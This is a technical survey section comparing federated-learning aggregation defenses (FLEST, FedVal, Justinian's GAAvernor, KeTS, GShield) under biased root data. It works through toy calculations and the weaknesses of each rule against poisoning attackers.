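A plain average separates the two middle patterns poorly because a few extreme scores can move it a lot. FLEST therefore averages only the middle half of the sorted scores. In the toy model with ten classes and no feature overlap, a balanced root dataset gives 80 honest clients a trust score of 0.60. If 20 attackers score zero, the plain average is 0.48 and the middle-half average is 0.60. If 80% of the root dataset is in one class and the attackers score 0.5, the plain average is 0.29 and the middle-half average is 0.18. The two situations therefore differ by 0.42 on the middle-half average, compared with 0.19 on the plain average.

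The server computes the same average for the confidence scores and sets $\gamma$ from the relative sizes of the two averages, $T$ and $C$. The toy calculations below use the simplest ratio of this kind, $T/(T+C)$.

### FLEST's results with biased root data

On MNIST-0.5, at a bias probability of 0.8, FLEST had an accuracy of 0.94 under the Trim attack, only 0.01 lower than with a balanced root dataset. In the original FLTrust study, FLTrust had an error of 0.16 in this setting, or an accuracy of 0.84, so FLEST improves on it by about ten percentage points if the two studies are comparable. The adaptive attack is a harder test, because it made FLTrust collapse at this bias level. The FLEST study reports a 41% advantage over FLTrust in that case.

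FLEST's accuracy under attack on MNIST-0.1 dropped noticeably once the bias exceeded 0.6. Its designers tested it against label flipping, the Trim attack and the adaptive attack against FLTrust, but not against the Krum attack, which broke FLTrust on MNIST-0.1 and Fashion-MNIST at a bias of 0.6. They acknowledge that none of the three attacks they used targeted FLEST itself.

The trust ratio fell as the root dataset became more biased, as intended. On MNIST-0.5, it averaged about 60% to 80% when the bias was small and 20% to 50% when it was very high, so even a badly biased root dataset kept a good deal of influence. The FLEST paper suggests that a server could treat a low ratio as a warning and collect new root data before the next round. This would be useful because accuracy without an attack gives so little warning of the bias.

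Short root updates or zero trust scores could have made FLTrust fail at a bias of 1.0 without an attack. A result from FLEST suggests the trust scores were the cause. FLEST also rescales every update to the length of the root update, yet it matched plain averaging on all four datasets at the same bias without an attack. FLEST's designers say FLTrust's trust scores were almost zero at high bias. Root updates could still have been shorter in the original FLTrust experiments, because the training settings were not identical.

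### The price of trusting the largest cluster

FLTrust can withstand a malicious majority on some datasets if its root data are representative, but FLEST assumes that attackers make up less than half of the clients. If most clients are malicious, most trust scores are low, which FLEST treats as a sign of biased root data. It then shifts weight from the root dataset to the largest cluster, which probably consists of attackers.

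As with SafeFL, an honest majority may not be enough. If K-means splits 80 honest clients by main class into ten clusters of eight, 20 attackers who send similar updates can form the largest cluster.

In the toy model, the attackers' weight under FLEST depends heavily on which cluster is largest. Suppose 80% of the root dataset comes from class 1, and the 20 attackers each have a trust score of 0.5. FLTrust gives them a combined 35% of the weight. If the largest cluster's average matches the average of all honest clients, FLEST cuts this to 21%, roughly their share of the clients. If the attackers form the largest cluster, their weight rises to 41%. (The example assumes that their updates have a cosine of 0.58 with the updates of clients rich in class 1 and 0.30 with those of other honest clients.) The measured accuracy of 0.94 suggests that the attackers did not gain this much weight under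 the Trim attack, but an attacker who knew the rule could try to do so.

Even without attackers, the confidence score can give too little weight to honest clients outside the largest cluster. If the largest cluster is the group rich in fives, its members get a confidence score of 1 and all other clients get 0.29. The group then has 28% of the confidence-based weight, although it makes up a tenth of the clients. In that case, the confidence score also suffers from a class mismatch, but between this group and the other clients rather than between the root dataset and the clients. A client with the only sevens may get low scores from both the root dataset and the clustering.

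Clients with only one class of data get low trust scores even when the root dataset is balanced, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate a problem with the root data. FLEST would still lower $\gamma$ and rely more on clustering, even though these clients are the hardest to cluster correctly.

*Federated Behavioural Planes* takes its second signal from each client's model instead of from a cluster. The paper argues that counterfactuals reveal how a model makes decisions and what data it learned from, even when the validation set is biased. An honest client whose data are not represented in that set should therefore do badly only on the loss-based score, while its counterfactuals still resemble those of other clients. That resemblance is doubtful if the client's data really are unusual.

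### Giving every class its own score

Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, keep loss scores but prevent large classes in the server's data from drowning out small ones. The server measures the loss $\ell_{ik}$ of client $i$'s model on its examples of each class $k$. It compares this with the clients' average loss on that class, $\bar\ell_k$, and divides the difference by the mean absolute deviation $D_k$, which measures how widely losses on that class vary. With $\bar\ell$ for the average loss over the whole validation set, the score is

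$$S_i=\sum_{k}\left[\max\left(1,\left(\frac{\bar\ell_k}{\bar\ell}\right)^{s_2}\right)\frac{s_1(\bar\ell_k-\ell_{ik})}{D_k}+3s_1\right]$$

Valadi and colleagues set $s_1=3$, so a client with average losses gets nine points per class. The exponent $s_2$ starts at 3, and in each round the server tries five values for it and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss.

The factor with the exponent gives extra credit for classes that the clients' models handle badly. For example, an honest client that specialises in sevens might have a loss one deviation better than average on sevens and one deviation worse on each of the other nine digits. Without the factor, this client would get 66 points, compared with 90 for an average client. If the average loss on sevens is twice the overall average, the factor is 8 and the client gets 87 points.

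Class proportions matter much less under this rule, because class 1 counts once whether the server has 80 examples of it or 10. They still affect $\bar\ell$ and the overall-loss term added in the experiments. A class with no examples has no term in the sum, so a specialist in that class only loses points.

The experiments support the rule when client data is skewed, but they don't show whether it works when server data is skewed, because Valadi and colleagues deliberately used a balanced validation set. In one CIFAR-10 test, 70% of the clients had no images of two of the ten classes. Most methods had near-zero final accuracy on those classes, but the model trained with FedVal learned them. The model trained with the loss-based removal rule from Fang and colleagues also learned them to some extent, probably because the rule favoured clients with all ten classes.

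On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset divided by writer, FedVal raised accuracy on lowercase letters from 32% under plain averaging to 53%. The comparison with loss-based removal is less fair on this dataset because that rule's validation set had the training data's class proportions, in which lowercase letters are rare, while FedVal's validation set and the test data were both balanced.

FedVal needed little server data. One example per class was enough against an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, and 7.5 per class were enough against an attack that relabelled horses as deer. Valadi and colleagues recommend about ten per class. FedVal also trained successfully when 80% of the clients were malicious, which a rule based on the largest cluster would be unlikely to do.

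FedVal does depend on the other clients through its averages. Colluding attackers could manipulate the mean with one very large loss, since cross-entropy has no upper limit. Valadi and colleagues recognise that the mean can be manipulated, but consider this mostly irrelevant for classification because they take the loss to have a natural limit. Suppose one of ten clients sends a model with an enormous loss on every class, and $D_k$ measures deviations between clients. The other nine are then all about 0.56 deviations better than average, whatever their real differences. The client that sent the model loses its weight, but a more subtle attacker among the nine gets about the same score as an honest client. Capping the loss would prevent this.

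### Learning the weights by trial

FLEST and FedVal compute weights from a fixed formula. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Justinian's GAAvernor*, have the server learn them through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to earn more reward. In every round, a small neural network takes in the clients' gradients $V_i$, the current model and the previous weights, and assigns each client a new weight $\alpha_i$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The server then updates the model and calculates the reward, which is the drop in loss on its own data:

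$$R=L_0(w)-L_0\Big(w-\lambda\sum_i\alpha_iV_i\Big)$$

The loss is scored for a whole combination of clients instead of for one client. Over many rounds, the network learns which clients tend to lead to rewards, so a single noisy measurement does less harm.

The server's data need only resemble the training data. Pan and colleagues call them a quasi-validation set and used fewer than ten examples at a time. Their theorem allows for the difference, and the limit on the final excess loss includes a term that more training does not reduce:

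$$\sqrt2\,\|f\|_\infty\sqrt{KL(P_m\|D)}$$

Here $\|f\|_\infty$ is the largest possible loss, and $KL(P_m\|D)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the server's distribution $P_m$ is from the clients' distribution $D$. In their tests on restaurant reviews and health records, the divergence was on the order of 0.01, which makes this term about 14% of the largest possible loss.

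Class mismatch quickly makes the bound useless. If the clients have ten equally common classes and the server lacks one, the divergence is 0.105 and the term is 46% of the maximum. If 80% of the server's data is in one class, the term is 165% of the maximum, so the theorem no longer excludes any outcome. The divergence is also infinite if the server has any examples of a class that no client holds, even though a few such examples might do little harm.

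The theory also makes an assumption that matters more for federated learning, that all workers, as Pan and colleagues call the clients, draw their data from the same distribution. They define any worker with a biased gradient as Byzantine, the usual term for faulty or malicious, so an honest client with only sevens counts as an attacker.

Their tests were somewhat closer to practice. On Yelp, each of ten workers had 20,000 restaurant reviews from a different US state, and the server's reviews came from outside those states. When half of the workers were malicious, accuracy was above 80%, compared with 84.5% without an attack, while accuracy with the older defenses was no better than guessing. In the health data, each of 50 workers had hospital records from a different state, and the server had records from Alaska. If Alaska was also one of the workers' states, one worker's data came from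 the same source as the server's.

These are among the few tests with server data from another region. But reviews from different states share a language and a subject, and the low divergence confirms that the mismatch was mild. The main attack was also crude. Malicious workers sent a vector with every entry at 0.5, plus noise so small that the vector was nearly the same every time. The server can detect such an update with a handful of roughly suitable examples.

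The health task has ten classes, so root data with fewer than ten examples always misses at least one. Pan and colleagues included attacks that target the missing classes in their study. Overall, they concluded that the method defends well against attackers who know something about the server's data. Like any loss score, though, it can protect a missing class only through the attack's effects on the other classes.

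They also tested a delayed attack, in which 70% of the workers turned malicious after 1,000 honest rounds. The learned weights adapted without a visible drop in accuracy.

### Comparing clients with their own past

*KeTS* (Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli, 2025) uses no root data and scores each client only by its earlier updates. The idea is that an honest client's updates change little from round to round because they keep pulling the model towards the same local data. An attacker who solves a new optimization problem every round sends more erratic updates.

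Every client starts with a trust score of 1. If $u_t$ is its update in round $t$, the score changes as follows:

$$T_t=\max\Big(0,\ T_{t-1}-0.1\big[1-\cos(u_t,u_{t-1})+\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|\big]\Big)$$

If the cosine is negative, the client's score immediately drops to zero and the client is permanently excluded. The server smooths the distribution of scores into a curve, splits it at its local minima and accepts only the clients in the segment with the highest scores. It then averages their updates, weighted by how much data each client has.

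The rule suits honest clients with unusual data, as long as those data stay the same. For example, if a client has only sevens, its data do not have to resemble a root dataset or any other client's data.

On MNIST, with skewed client data and a fifth of the clients malicious, KeTS kept accuracy above 82% under six attacks, compared with 83.8% for plain averaging without an attack. It did better than FLTrust under every attack. FLTrust needed more than 2,000 root examples to match KeTS, over three times as many as a client had. Gangwal and colleagues attribute this to a small root dataset differing too much from the clients' data.

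Their results allow for another explanation. The root dataset was balanced and came from the clients' pool, so it had no class or feature mismatch with the pooled data. FLTrust's accuracy also stayed about the same when they varied how similar the clients' data were to each other. If mismatch with individual clients were the main problem, accuracy should have risen as the clients' data became more similar.

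The length of the root update could account for the difference. The clients had about 600 examples each and trained for five passes in batches of 200, which is 15 steps per round. If the server trained the same way, 100 root examples would give it five steps, and 2,000 would give it 50. Because FLTrust shrinks every update to the length of the root update, a small root dataset would have slowed training considerably, and the experiment lasted only 50 rounds. Cao and colleagues, who trained for much longer, reached an error of about 0.05 on skewed MNIST with 100 root examples. The KeTS experiment did not separate the effect of slow training from that of inaccurate scoring of clients.

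### Attackers who are patient or consistent

KeTS can detect attackers who behave honestly at first if their updates then change direction abruptly. Gangwal and colleagues tested it with malicious clients that sent honest updates before starting their attack. The first malicious updates pointed more than 90 degrees away from the earlier honest ones, and KeTS excluded the attackers immediately. It also excluded attackers who switched to sending honest updates, because this too changed the direction suddenly.

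An attacker who changes the direction of their updates gradually would probably succeed. Suppose the attacker sends updates of length 0.1 and turns them by 10 degrees per round. Each turn lowers the trust score by about 0.003. After 18 rounds the updates point in the opposite direction, but the attacker still has a score of 0.94. Gangwal and colleagues did not test an attack like this.

An even simpler attack is to send the same vector in every round. The client then has a penalty of zero and keeps a perfect score, however harmful or long the vector is. The nearly constant vectors that Pan and colleagues used as their crude attack would therefore score very well under KeTS. Honest clients always lose a little trust, so the top segment could end up containing only attackers.

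Gangwal and colleagues confirm the weakness for sign flipping, in which a malicious client trains normally and then reverses its update. On Fashion-MNIST with fairly mild skew, accuracy under this attack was 30% with KeTS and 65% with FLTrust. An extended version of KeTS, which also compares clients with the previous global update and discards those that differ too much, reached 73%. This version assumes that attackers are in the minority, and it again causes difficulty for honest clients who differ from the majority.

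The basic rule can also exclude an honest client whose data has genuinely changed. If a hospital begins to treat different patients, the direction of its updates may change sharply, and a single negative cosine permanently excludes the hospital. The sudden switch from handwritten digits to house numbers in the experiments by Choi and colleagues could have this effect.

The other is a long training run, because trust scores can only fall. If an honest client has a cosine of 0.99 and a distance of 0.02 between consecutive updates, its score falls by 0.003 per round and reaches zero after about 330 rounds. The tests lasted 30 to 80 rounds, whereas Cao and colleagues trained for 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10. A server would need some way to restore trust over time.

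### A trusted opening phase

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) also use no root data in *GShield*. They assume that no client is malicious during the first rounds, which they call safe rounds, and learn from these what honest updates look like.

In each safe round, the server compares the gradients of the model's last layer and splits the clients into two clusters. It treats the larger, denser cluster as benign, uses only that cluster to train the model and records the mean and standard deviation of its similarity scores. After the last safe round it averages these figures to get $\mu$ and $\sigma$. From then on, it accepts a client with similarity score $\text{sim}_i$ only if

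$$\frac{|\text{sim}_i-\mu|}{\sigma}\le z$$

where $z$ is a fixed threshold. The test works in both directions, so a client can also fail by being too similar.

Sameera and colleagues tested 5, 10 and 15 safe rounds with 50 clients whose data had skewed classes. The attackers relabelled examples of one class as another. The table shows the percentage of test examples from the attacked class that the model still classified correctly when 25% of the clients were malicious. The other defenses were Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and FLAME, which also filters out anomalous models. All four had the same number of rounds without attackers.

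| Dataset | GShield, 5 safe rounds | GShield, 10 safe rounds | GShield, 15 safe rounds | Best other defense, 5 safe rounds | Best other defense, 15 safe rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 76.8 | 75.2 | 62.3 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 59.9 | 58.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3 | 90.2 | 94.0 | 88.8 | 93.7 |
| EMNIST digits | 97.9 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 87.3 | 86.9 |

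GShield led in every row, by a very large margin on the first network-traffic dataset and by very little on Fashion-MNIST with 15 safe rounds. The comparison did not include FLTrust. Adding safe rounds did not reliably improve the results, and it clearly worsened them on two datasets. The study does not explain the decline. A longer safe phase gives the server more observations, but the server then also averages over more of the training, during which honest updates may change.

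The opening phase can be unrepresentative, much as a root dataset can. During these rounds, GShield assumes that every client is honest but still discards the smaller cluster. If ten of 50 clients have most of the sevens and form that cluster, neither the baseline nor the early model includes their updates. Updates from a client with rare data can look just like the outliers and low-quality updates that Sameera and colleagues say make up the smaller cluster.

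Which clients take part early also matters. In the experiments, half of the clients took part in each round, so a given client had a 97% chance of appearing at least once in five rounds of random selection. If a large phone network selected 1% of its users per round, the chance would be about 5%. If phones train only while charging overnight, a short opening phase could miss whole time zones.

The baseline can also become outdated. In early rounds, most honest clients train the model on the same basic patterns, and their updates may agree more than they do later. Clients that join later may have data that no client had at the start. Because GShield fixes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ after the safe rounds, it would score all later updates, including those from new clients, against the old baseline.

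The assumption of an honest start is hard to verify, too. An attacker who already controls clients in the first round can help define normal behaviour. An attacker who waits until later leaves the baseline intact, but can learn which similarity scores are typical and craft updates to match. Sameera and colleagues did not test either strategy, and all their attacks used false labels instead of crafted updates.

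### The rules compared

Of these five rules, only FLEST has published results for root datasets with systematically varied class proportions. The last column of the table below lists both reported failures and weaknesses inferred from the rules.

| Rule | What it trusts | Mismatch in the tests | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEST | Root data and the largest cluster of clients | Root data with 10% to 100% of examples from one class | A malicious majority, or attackers who form the largest cluster |
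| FedVal | Server data with examples of every class | Skewed clients, but balanced server data | A class missing from the server data, or extreme losses that distort the averages |
| Justinian's GAAvernor | A few server examples from a similar source | Reviews and health records from other US states, with too few examples to cover all ten health classes | Strong mismatch, or harm limited to classes the server lacks |
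| KeTS | Each client's consistency over time | Skewed clients, no root data | Constant or slowly changing attacks, sudden changes in honest data, long training |
| GShield | Honest clients in the first rounds | Skewed clients, no root data | Early attackers, honest groups missing from the opening phase, later changes in the data |
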